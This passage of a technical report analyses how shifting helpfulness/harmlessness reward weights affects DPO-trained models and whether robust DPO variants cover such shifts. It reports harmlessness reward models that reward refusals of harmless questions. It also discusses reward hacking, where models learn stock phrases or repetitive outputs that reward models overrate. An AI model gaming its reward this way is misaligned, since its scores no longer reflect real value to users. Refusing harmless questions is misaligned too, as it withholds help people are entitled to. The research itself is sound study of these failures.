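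Models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned both, and the larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Multiplying the weight on the harmlessness loss by ten reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The conflict between the two goals seems unusual, since adding comparisons of summaries to the mix did not harm large models.

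Scoring below chance is strong evidence that the reward models disagree, but weaker evidence that the qualities conflict, because the two parts of the dataset contain different prompts. A model trained only on attempts to provoke harm may learn to prefer refusals even in reply to harmless questions.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models from six small base models, a third on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a third on the harmlessness part, and a third on both. On a set of ordinary instruction-following pairs, the helpfulness models chose correctly 96% of the time and the harmlessness models 16%, so they must have disagreed on at least 80% of the pairs. On prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, the harmlessness models were right only 6% of the time. They did better than the helpfulness models,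 74% to 23%, on one set of trick questions in which the worse response looks good on the surface.

The models trained on both parts often lost what the specialists had learned. On average, they got right only 57% of the helpfulness items that at least one specialist had, and 62% of the harmlessness items. Tanwar and Atanasova traced this to the models' internal units, or neurons. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other. Copying these shared neurons' activity into a combined model shifted its judgments in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness or a harmlessness model. Bai and colleagues found that larger models handle a blend better, so some of this interference may come from the models' small size.

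Using such models as gold rewards also puts their mistakes into the labels. Lee and colleagues found that their HH-RLHF harmlessness model rewarded refusals to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", while a second harmlessness model penalized them. If reweighting flips the label on a pair that includes such a refusal, the flip doesn't represent any plausible change in human priorities.

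Annotators' labels suggest a milder conflict. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the more helpful response was the less harmless one in 54% of pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. Lee and colleagues' reward models disagreed on 74% of pairs when they scored new responses to BeaverTails prompts, though the difference in responses may explain part of the gap. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) found even less opposition. Training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness changed a model's parameters in moderately similar directions, and the trade-off between the two was small. This similarity can't be converted into a flip rate, but it is evidence against treating the two qualities as opposites.

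When Li and colleagues trained on subsets with fewer conflicting pairs, models for different weights performed more alike. But a high flip rate doesn't guarantee that the models will differ. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a general reward model and a measure of summary faithfulness ranked 56% of pairs differently, yet models trained separately for each set of weights were almost the same. If two qualities are nearly unrelated, many sampled pairs will conflict, but a good model can often produce a response that does well on both.

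### Correlations in HelpSteer and ArmoRM

Xu and colleagues took the prompts for their ArmoRM experiment from HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. *HelpSteer2* (2024) lists the correlation between helpfulness and each of the other human ratings. The last column below gives the formula's result for each correlation, assuming equal spread.

| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness | Flip rate when its weight goes from 0.1 to 0.9 |
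|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 | 9% |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 28% |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 37% |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 41% |

Moving the weight from helpfulness to correctness would change few labels, while moving it to verbosity would change many. These estimates are rough because the correlations cover responses to many different prompts, whereas a label depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The ratings are also whole numbers from 0 to 4, so many responses tie.

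The formula can be far off, as it is for the original HelpSteer. Helpfulness and verbosity ratings in that dataset correlate at 0.26, so the two would conflict on 42% of pairs if the differences were normally distributed. Li and colleagues found a conflict between any of the dataset's five qualities in only 18% of pairs.

The correlations between a reward model's scores can also differ from those between the human ratings. Wang and colleagues found strong correlations with verbosity in ArmoRM, so an experimenter who relied on the human correlation of 0.06 could expect 41% of labels to flip but see far fewer flips.

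### What to report

The experimenter already has every reward's score for every response, so they can easily measure the flip rate by checking whether each pair's mixed difference changes sign between the training weights and the test weights. This requires the same pairs under both sets of weights, but no assumption about the distribution. The calculation should use the scores, not labels drawn at random from them, because two sets of labels drawn with identical weights will disagree on 39% of pairs if the better response wins 73% of draws.

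A single flip rate describes only one change of weights. Papers should also report the standard deviation of each reward's score differences within pairs, and the correlation between the rewards' differences. With these, a reader can see whether one reward dominates the mixture and estimate the flip rate for other weights. If the formula's estimate is far from the measured rate, the differences are probably far from normally distributed, and a histogram of the tipping points would better show which changes of weights matter.

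## What can be measured when the true preferences are known?

A dataset of human comparisons shows which of two particular responses someone preferred. It doesn't cover the responses that a newly trained model will write, and researchers would have to ask the same people again to learn what they would choose under other priorities. A gold reward model removes both limits because it can score any response under any set of weights.

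This makes very large experiments practical. Sun and colleagues carried out more than 12,000 runs that differed in base model, number of labels, label noise and choice of pairs. In each run, a reward model picked the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and the gold model measured how much better these picks were than the base model's usual responses. Two of their pair types, the middle-ranked pairs and the best-and-worst pairs, can only be made if a reward model ranks the responses.

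A simulated rater also has exact preference probabilities. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) compared methods for choosing which response pairs to send to raters, using a reward model in place of the raters. They knew that the simulated raters preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time, so they could track whether each method's estimate was on the right side of 50%. A method with uncertainty estimates recovered from an early mistake, while one without them settled on the wrong response. With human raters, distinguishing 57.5% from an even split would take about 180 judgments of the same pair.

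In a reweighting test, the experimenter can change $\alpha$ in small steps to find where a model starts to do badly, whereas a survey can compare only existing groups of people.

### The best model for each set of weights

A low score at the new weights may mean that the model serves the new priorities badly, or that no model could do much better. To find out which, the experimenter can train a second model directly for the new weights. This second model is the oracle policy (a policy is a model that chooses responses), and the gap between its score and the frozen model's score is the regret.

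One model in an earlier example scored 0.64 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.49 at $\alpha = 0.3$, a drop of 0.15. If an oracle for $\alpha = 0.3$ scores 0.52, training on the wrong weights accounts for only 0.03 of the drop, and the other 0.12 would have occurred even with the right weights.

Training an oracle for every test weight is expensive, but there is a shortcut. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives the optimal policy for any linear combination of rewards from the optimal policies for the separate rewards. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the optimal policies for $r_1$ and $r_2$ at the same $\beta$, the oracle for weight $\alpha$ is

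$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\; \pi_2(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

In principle, two trained models therefore supply an oracle for every $\alpha$. But the formula applies to whole responses, and a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so combining the two models' next-token probabilities in the same way is an approximation. Averaging their parameters would take even less computation, but *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) constructs cases in which no weighted average of the parameters gives the optimal policy. It is safer to train an oracle directly for a few values of $\alpha$ and check the approximation against it.

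### The exact cost of a shift

The regret has an exact formula if training finds the best trade-off between reward and drift from the reference model. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi'(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. At weight $\alpha$, training maximizes

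$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\alpha(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

As in the derivation of DPO, the optimum $\pi_\alpha$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_\alpha/\beta}$, so $r_\alpha = \beta \log(\pi_\alpha/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_\alpha$. When this replaces $r_\alpha$ in the objective, the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

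$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \beta \log Z_\alpha - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\alpha)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, used this relation to argue that such training amounts to updating the reference model on evidence from the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for models that act over many steps. The term $\beta \log Z_\alpha$ is the same for every policy, and the KL term is zero only for $\pi_\alpha$. A policy that is optimal for $\alpha_0$ therefore loses exactly

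$$J_\alpha(\pi_\alpha) - J_\alpha(\pi_{\alpha_0}) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\alpha_0} \,\|\, \pi_\alpha)$$

This is the loss on one prompt, and averaging it over prompts gives the loss for a dataset. The same formula works for any other policy in place of $\pi_{\alpha_0}$, including one trained with robust DPO. The loss then also includes any shortfall caused by imperfect training.

For small changes there is a simpler version. Let $D = r_1 - r_2$ and $\delta = \alpha - \alpha_0$. Changing the weight adds $\delta D$ to the reward, so $\pi_\alpha$ is proportional to $\pi_{\alpha_0}\, e^{\delta D/\beta}$, and

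$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\alpha_0} \,\|\, \pi_\alpha) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\alpha_0}}\big[e^{\delta D/\beta}\big] - \frac{\delta}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\alpha_0}}[D]$$

In a power series in $\delta$, the first-order terms cancel and the second-order term is $\delta^2\, \mathrm{Var}(D)/(2\beta^2)$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2\; \mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2)}{2\beta}$$

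The variance is over the old policy's responses to the same prompt. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 0.1, changing the weight by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.002, and changing it by 0.4 gives a loss of 0.008. Doubling the change quadruples the loss, so a test that uses only small changes will make almost any model look robust. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves a similar limit for reward errors in general, where the loss is at most $1/\beta$ times an average of the squared difference between the true reward and the one used in training.

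The loss depends on the correlation between the two rewards, as the flip rate did. If both rewards have standard deviation $s$ and their correlation is $\rho$, then $\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = 2s^2(1-\rho)$, so the same change of weights causes a loss 9.5 times as large at a correlation of −0.9 as at 0.8.

In the locked-car example, the approximation is close for a small change in $\alpha$ but far too low for a large one. Suppose the reference model produces responses A and B equally often and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy for $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ produces A 88% of the time, while the oracle for $\alpha = 0.3$ produces it 5% of the time. The exact loss is 0.23, and the approximation gives 0.13. If $\alpha$ falls only to 0.75, the exact loss is 0.0015, and the approximation gives 0.0013.

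The smaller change also gives the old policy a higher average reward than the oracle. At $\alpha = 0.75$, response A is still better than B by 0.15. The old policy writes A 88% of the time and the oracle 82%, so the old policy's average reward is about 0.009 higher. The oracle scores higher on the full objective only because it stays closer to the reference model. For this kind of situation, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) defines separate losses with and without the penalty for moving away from the reference model. An experimenter who reports only average reward may find that a model trained for other weights beats the oracle, even though nothing went wrong in training. Subtracting the penalty from both scores avoids this problem.

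For DPO, the formula also depends on how the experimenter made the labels. If the labels come from random draws with multiplier $k$, DPO's target is the optimal policy at penalty $\beta/k$, so $\beta/k$ replaces $\beta$ in the formulas. If the higher-scoring response is always labeled as preferred, DPO has no finite optimum, and the only way to measure the regret is to train an oracle with the same procedure.

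### Preferences that drift during data collection

When the true preferences are known, an experimenter can also decide when they change. Son and colleagues needed this control to test non-stationary DPO, their method for discounting old labels. The method multiplies the loss on each label by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, once for every time step since the label was collected. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label from 50 steps ago counts about 8% as much as a new one.

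Their simplest experiment used no language model. Eight numbers determined the preferences among 16 possible responses. For the first 33 of 100 time steps, the numbers were 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Over the next 33 steps, each 1 gradually became a 0 and each 0 a 1, and then the numbers stayed fixed. Each step supplied 20 comparisons, and the test used 100 comparisons from step 101. Standard DPO had the lowest accuracy. Training only on a window of recent steps eventually did about as well as discounting, but took longer.

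In their language model experiments with Llama-2-7B, Son and colleagues simulated a sudden change in preferences by switching reward models. The labels on 10,000 response pairs came from PairRM before the change and from ArmoRM after it. The change occurred at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100. They also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, and whose labels would therefore flip, from 50% to 100%. When nearly all the labels flipped and the change came late, standard DPO mostly learned the old preferences, and non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate.

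At flip rates of 70% or less, the two methods did about equally well. Moving the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 on two uncorrelated rewards with equal spread flips only 43% of labels, so the benefit appeared only for shifts larger than most reweighting would produce.

Another experiment gradually shifted the reward from ArmoRM's helpfulness score to its safety score, using 15,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Non-stationary DPO beat standard DPO's accuracy by more than 10 points. The paper's formula for the gradual change has its two weights reversed. As printed, it would make the reward jump to safety at step 33, drift back to helpfulness, and jump to safety again at step 66.

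In their theory, Son and colleagues define regret as the oracle's average reward minus the trained policy's, without the KL penalty. Their experiments measure only accuracy on existing pairs, so they don't show how much worse standard DPO's own responses would have been for users with the new preferences.

### Simulated populations

Weights can vary between people as well as over time. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) built a large set of simulated users from ten reward models. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and eight responses to each from strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Each simulated user has ten weights that sum to 1, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the reward models' scores.

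Each user's weights are random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter $c$ determines how mixed the user's preferences are. Almost all of a user's weight falls on one reward model when $c$ is very small, while a large $c$ gives every user nearly equal weights and therefore similar preferences. The sum of a user's squared weights measures how unevenly the weight is spread. It is 1 if one reward model has all the weight and 0.1 if the ten share it equally. Its expected value is $(1+c)/(1+10c)$, or 0.70 at $c = 0.05$, the value that Zollo and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

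These users disagreed far more than users simulated by prompting a model with descriptions of different people, a common alternative. A majority of these users preferred the same response on only about half of the prompts, compared with about 90% for the alternative. This difference does not show whether these users resemble real people.

Zollo and colleagues then used the weights to test personalization. They gave a chatbot a few examples of responses that a user had liked or disliked, had it write a new response, and scored that response with the user's own weighted sum. Giving only liked responses worked best. In a harder version, the user's earlier prompts were unrelated to the new one, so the system took examples from similar users in a database of 10,000, which helped only slightly. A dataset of human ratings would not have worked for either experiment, because it would contain no ratings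 of the chatbot's new responses.

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) reused the prompts, responses and reward models to study people with unusual preferences. They simulated 100 users with $c = 0.001$, which makes the expected sum of squared weights 0.99, so nearly every user follows a single reward model. This is a population mixture, in which users differ from each other but hardly any of them weighs several qualities. To measure how common a user's preferences are, they had every other user label the same pairs and computed how often the labels matched. Doing this with real people would require everyone to rate everyone else's pairs. The 15 users with the lowest agreement became the minority group.

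A standard reward model trained on everyone's labels predicted 88% of the majority's choices and 57% of the minority's. Two methods that personalize the reward model did even worse for the minority, at 50% and 34%. PAFO trains one reward model on everyone and a specialist on the minority, then trains a single model to reproduce, for each group, the score gaps of the model that suits it better. This final model predicted 91% of the majority's choices and 75% of the minority's. The specialist alone predicted 87% of the minority's choices but only 74% of the majority's.

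The improvement over a standard reward model is large, but much of it doesn't require PAFO. A personalized reward model trained with more weight on minority labels reached 73% for the minority. PAFO's lead over that method is five of the 300 test pairs (15 users with 20 pairs each).

### Errors in the gold model

Within an experiment, a gold model's scores are true by definition, so its errors matter only when researchers want to draw conclusions about people. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated rater, a reward model, agreed with held-out human labels on 75.5% of helpfulness comparisons and 74.8% of harmlessness comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov used a 32-billion-parameter gold model for creative writing. It agreed with 79% of held-out labels, which were based on how many Reddit votes the stories received.

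Some of the remaining disagreement arises because people also disagree with one another. Korbak and colleagues list agreement rates from several projects. Pairs of raters agreed 68% of the time in one and 72% in another. In the project that produced the data for Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated rater, raters and researchers agreed only 63% of the time. A model that matches 75% of such labels may be close to the best possible.

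Systematic errors are more worrying than random ones because collecting more labels doesn't average them out. *DeDPO* (2026) found that a model's choices between images were about 80% accurate when compared with human choices, and that its mistakes followed identifiable patterns. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the gap between model-made labels and real preferences as one reason to train robustly.

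The approximate formula for lost reward lets us compare such errors with a change of weights. Moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 changes the reward by $r_1 - r_2$. If the gold model's error on responses to the same prompt has the same standard deviation as $r_1 - r_2$, optimizing for the gold model instead of people's true preferences loses about as much reward as moving all the weight from one reward to the other. With the earlier numbers, that loss is 0.05, over six times the loss from changing the weight by 0.4. A reweighting test can therefore measure a small simulated shift precisely while missing a larger mismatch between the gold model and people's true preferences.

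### Models that exploit the gold model

Accuracy on existing pairs also doesn't show what happens when training pushes a model toward responses that the gold model scores too highly. Like Gao and colleagues, Raychev and colleagues could detect this because they trained against smaller reward models and kept the gold model for scoring. Their smaller models were generative judges, which are language models that write a verdict on two responses. These judges were trained on the gold model's labels for pairs of stories, then supplied the preferences for training story-writing models with DPO.

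Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of pairs than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause. Ratings often fell late in training. The average drop from peak to finish was 60 points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

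The gold model revealed these declines, but its preferences were questionable too. In one setting with a verdict-only judge, when the trained model's gold rating was highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare the best outputs from the two kinds of training, it chose those from verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

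A reweighting test is more exposed to this problem because the same gold models usually label the training data and score the results. The score will show whether DPO has learned the gold preferences badly, but it will also rise if the model learns to write responses that the gold models overrate.

Such exploitation can also distort the measured loss from a shift. Suppose a model learns a stock phrase that adds 0.1 to its helpfulness score without helping anyone. The phrase adds 0.08 to the mixed score at $\alpha = 0.8$ and only 0.03 at $\alpha = 0.3$, so 0.05 of the drop in score between those weights reflects no loss to users. The oracle for $\alpha = 0.3$ can raise its score more with a phrase that exploits errors in the harmlessness model, which could make the frozen model look even worse.

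The KL penalty limits how far a model can move toward overrated responses, but it isn't a reliable defense. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty let a model gain more of the imperfect reward at the same distance from the starting model, but no more of the gold reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. A model can then raise its average score a lot by making a few hugely overrated responses slightly more likely, while staying close to the starting model. Scores between 0 and 1, like those of the emotion classifier, rule out this extreme case, but a model can still exploit smaller errors.

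A better check is to score the final responses with reward models that weren't used for labeling. A reweighting test then needs a second reward model for each quality, so that the experimenter can apply the same weights to the new scores. An easy partial version is to label with one of ArmoRM's two helpfulness scores and evaluate with the other, but both rely on the same frozen base model, so they may miss the same flaws. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that combining several reward models improves robustness but still leaves some errors that a model can exploit.

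Human judgments are the strongest check, and they don't have to cover the whole experiment. Raters could compare the frozen model's responses with the oracle's, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. About 400 comparisons on each would be enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split.

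## Do robust training methods guard against this kind of shift?

Robust DPO minimizes the worst loss over an ambiguity set, so its guarantee covers users with new priorities only if the set contains the data those users would produce. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that, in general, the shifts a method protects against depend on the ambiguity set itself, not only on its radius. With reweighted rewards, the experimenter knows which labels flip and can therefore check exactly whether the set covers a given shift.

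The method definitions below come from the papers that introduced them. The calculations of whether each set contains the flipped labels are original to this report, except where a source is named.

### The worst-case objective

Let $z$ be one labeled comparison, $\ell(z;\theta)$ its DPO loss, and $P_0$ the distribution of the training data. Xu and colleagues train the model to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{P:\, D(P,\,P_0)\,\le\,\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

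Here $D$ measures how far $P$ is from the training distribution, and $\rho$ is the radius of the set (unrelated to the correlation $\rho$ used earlier). If the new distribution $Q$ lies within the radius, the model's loss on it can't exceed the worst-case loss that training minimized. This limit doesn't apply outside the radius. Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters of their robust models converge to the robust optimum with an error proportional to $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ comparisons, and Sahu and Wells improve this to $n^{-1/2}$. These guarantees concern how well training solves the problem for a given set, so they hold whether or not the set includes the users' new preferences.

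Making the set very large doesn't help either. The margin by which the model favors the response labeled as preferred is $M = \beta\,(u_\theta(y_w) - u_\theta(y_l))$. The loss on the pair is $\varphi(M) = \log(1+e^{-M})$, and if the label flips it becomes $\varphi(-M)$. The average of the two is at least $\log 2$, with equality only at $M = 0$. So if the set contains both the training labels and their complete reversal, the best worst-case loss is $\log 2$, which the reference model achieves without any training. A useful set has to include the flips that new weights would cause and leave out most of the others.

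### KLDPO: more weight on hard examples

Xu and colleagues' KLDPO measures distance by the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$. They show that the worst distribution in the set gives example $i$ a weight

$$w_i \propto e^{\,\ell(z_i;\theta)/\tau}$$

so examples with a high loss count for more. The temperature $\tau$ takes the place of the radius, and a lower $\tau$ concentrates the weight more. In their Llama experiments, Xu and colleagues used values from 0.1 down to 0.005. At 0.1, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. At 0.005 it gets almost 500 million times the weight, although they also set $\beta$ to 0.01 in these runs, which keeps most differences in loss small.

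If the higher-scoring response always gets the label "preferred", a label that flips under the new weights goes from a probability of zero in training to a probability of one. The KL divergence then includes the term $1 \cdot \log(1/0)$, which is infinite. One flipped pair in a million therefore puts the new distribution outside the set at every finite radius. The same holds for the chi-squared divergence, another distance that Sahu and Wells use, because it is defined only when everything possible under the new distribution was also possible under the old one.

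If the labels are random draws, the divergence is finite. Take a pair in which the first response led by 2 under the old weights and trails by 2 under the new ones. Its chance of being preferred falls from 88% to 12%, and the pair contributes

$$0.12 \log\frac{0.12}{0.88} + 0.88 \log\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 1.52 \text{ nats}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The prompts and pairs don't change, so the divergence for a whole dataset is the average over its pairs. If 43% of pairs reversed in this way and the rest stayed the same, the dataset's divergence would be 0.65 nats.

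In practice, though, KLDPO can only reweight comparisons already in the dataset. With random draws, about 12% of the labels on pairs like this one favor the trailing response, and KLDPO could imitate the shift by multiplying the weights of those labels by 7.4 and dividing the others by 7.4. But it gives more weight to examples with high loss, which can also include chance labels on pairs where one response is better on both rewards. If the labels aren't random, the dataset has no contrary labels to emphasize, so the extra weight goes to pairs whose old labels the model has not yet learned. Many of these are probably near-ties under the training weights, which a small change is most likely to flip, so KLDPO may push the model hardest toward the labels most likely to become wrong.

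A related method, Dr.DPO, weights examples in the opposite direction. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) gives the Dr.DPO loss, which in the present notation is $-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big]$. The gradient weights each example in proportion to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$, so examples with higher loss have less influence. That makes sense for random noise, where a high loss suggests a wrong label.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses the total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. When labels are certain, this distance equals the flip rate, so a radius of 0.43 would cover a flip rate of 43%. But the paper's algorithm also only reweights the examples in each training batch, moving up to a share $\rho$ of the weight to those with the highest loss, so it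 never trains on a flipped label. Mandal et al. designed it for changes in the prompts, where the old examples can still be informative about the new distribution.

### WDPO: small changes to the text

The Wasserstein distance is the least total cost of moving probability from one distribution to another, given a cost for each move. It doesn't require the distributions to overlap, which Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe as its main advantage over the KL divergence. A set of distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data can, in principle, include ones with flipped labels. If flipping a label costs 1, flipping 43% of the labels moves the distribution a distance of at most 0.43.

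The worst case over this set is too hard to compute for a language model, so Xu and colleagues' WDPO adds a penalty to the ordinary loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z\, \ell(z;\theta)\|^2}$$

The gradient $\nabla_z$ measures how fast the loss changes when the example changes slightly. The theory behind this approximation assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset size $n$ grows, but a preference shift doesn't get smaller with more data.

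The approximation also leaves out the labels. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't change by a small amount, so Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model. The penalty therefore favors models whose loss barely changes when the embeddings move slightly. Flipping a label would mean swapping the two responses, a much larger change than a gradient describes. So although the set in WDPO's theory could contain the reweighted labels, the penalty used in training covers only small changes to the embeddings.

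Xu and colleagues' implementation also departs from the theory by dropping the square root from the penalty. They do this to make training stable across many processors, and justify it by noting that $\sqrt{x} < x$ when $x > 1$. When the average squared gradient is below 1, the inequality reverses, so the penalty is weaker than the formula's.

### TPO: a limited chance of flipping

Jian and Yang change the labels directly. TPO has separate radii for shifts in the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferences. For preferences, each observed label can flip with a probability $\varepsilon$ of at most $\rho$. The expected loss on a pair is then

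$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(M) + \varepsilon\,\varphi(-M) = \varphi(M) + \varepsilon M$$

because $\varphi(-M) - \varphi(M) = M$. If $M$ is positive, the worst choice is $\varepsilon = \rho$. If $M$ is negative, the model already orders the pair wrongly and a flip would only lower the loss, so the worst choice is $\varepsilon = 0$. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\varphi(M) + \rho\,\max(M, 0)$$

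For positive margins its slope is $\rho - 1/(1+e^M)$, which is zero at

$$M^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

At $\rho = 0.2$ the target margin is 1.39, and the model gives the preferred response an 80% chance of winning. At $\rho = 0.5$ or more the target is zero, so the model learns nothing from the label.

For any smaller radius, the target has the same sign as in ordinary DPO. If the model can fit every pair, TPO gives it the same preferences as DPO, but weaker, and it orders every flipped pair wrongly under the new weights. This is consistent with the set's limit, which applies to each pair separately. A pair that flips with certainty is therefore outside the set for any $\rho$ below 1, even if no other pair in the dataset flips.

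One fix is to limit the share of flips in the whole dataset instead, so that a limit of 0.43 would cover a flip rate of 43%. But flipping a label raises the loss by the pair's margin $M$, so the worst case would flip the pairs with the largest margins. In many of those pairs, one response is probably better on both rewards, and no change of weights can flip their labels.

### DPO-PRO: a range of preference probabilities

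*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* introduces DPO-PRO, which also leaves the prompts and responses alone. The paper argues that a set covering the whole data distribution wastes protection on unlikely prompts and responses, whereas collecting more data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty about preferences. For each pair, DPO-PRO starts from an estimated probability $q$ that the first response is preferred, and considers every $p$ for which

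$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho$$

The worst case is the lowest probability in this range, $q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, if the model favors the first response, and the highest, $q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, if it favors the second. Both stay between 0 and 1. The paper shows that the result is ordinary DPO plus a confidence penalty that is largest when $q$ is near one half.

The set includes reversed preferences for close pairs. At $\rho = 0.1$, the largest radius that the paper tests, the range around $q$ includes 50% if $q$ is between 35% and 65%. For these pairs, a margin of zero minimizes the worst-case loss, so the model favors neither response. For a pair with $q = 88\%$, the worst-case probability is 78%, and the target margin falls from 2 to 1.26 without changing sign. DPO-PRO therefore protects against a slight change of weights on near-ties. It gives no protection if labels are certain,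 because $q(1-q)$ is then zero and the only allowed value of $p$ is $q$. The paper suggests replacing labels of 1 and 0 with $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ in this case, but every pair then gets the same range, as in TPO.

The table shows the smallest radius that covers each of three changes in a single pair. In the first, the labels for the locked-car pair are drawn at random and $\alpha$ falls from 0.8 to 0.3. TPO's column gives the required flip probability for observed labels.

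| Chance that the first response is preferred | KL divergence (nats) | TPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 55% to 43% | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| From 88% to 12% | 1.52 | 0.86 | 5.52 |
| From 100% to 0% | infinite | 1 | no radius is enough |

In the second row, DPO-PRO would need a radius 55 times the largest in its paper, and TPO would need a radius so large that it learns nothing from any label. The sets can cover changes that barely affect the labels, but they can't cover clear reversals.

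### Uncertainty about the weights themselves

All these sets include changes that reweighting cannot produce. When $\alpha$ changes from 0.8 to 0.3, only the pairs with tipping points between those values flip, and they all flip together. A set that allowed only such changes would be a range of weights from $a$ to $b$. It would be much smaller and would still contain every shift in the test.

With such a range, a developer could look for the policy with the best worst-case score:

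$$\max_\pi\; \min_{a\le\alpha\le b}\; J_\alpha(\pi)$$

As before, $J_\alpha(\pi)$ is the average mixed reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. For a fixed policy, $J_\alpha$ is linear in $\alpha$. For a fixed $\alpha$, it is concave in the policy's response probabilities. If the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, the minimax theorem lets us exchange the two steps:

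$$\max_\pi \min_\alpha J_\alpha(\pi) = \min_\alpha \max_\pi J_\alpha(\pi) = \min_\alpha V(\alpha), \qquad V(\alpha) = \beta \log Z_\alpha$$

For many prompts, $V$ is the average of $\beta \log Z_\alpha$ over them. The weight $\alpha^*$ that minimizes $V$ is called the least favorable weight. The best worst-case policy is $\pi_{\alpha^*}$, the ordinary optimum for that weight.

With two rewards, this can be proved directly. The slope of $V$ at $\alpha$ is the average of $r_1 - r_2$ over the responses of $\pi_\alpha$. If $\alpha^*$ lies strictly inside the range, the slope at $\alpha^*$ is zero, so $\pi_{\alpha^*}$ has the same average on both rewards and scores $V(\alpha^*)$ under any weights. No policy has a better worst case, because no policy scores above $V(\alpha^*)$ at $\alpha^*$. If $\alpha^*$ is an endpoint, the slope there implies that $\pi_{\alpha^*}$ scores lowest at that endpoint,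 so the same argument applies.

The application to reward weights is new here, but the general result is known. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) both prove it for uncertainty about a learned reward model. The second paper lists the conditions, including that the policy can be any distribution over responses. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) makes the same exchange for a set of target reward models. The result generally requires the set of rewards to contain every weighted average of its members. For example, if users might care only about helpfulness or only about harmlessness, the best compromise is usually optimal for a weight in between, which none of them holds.

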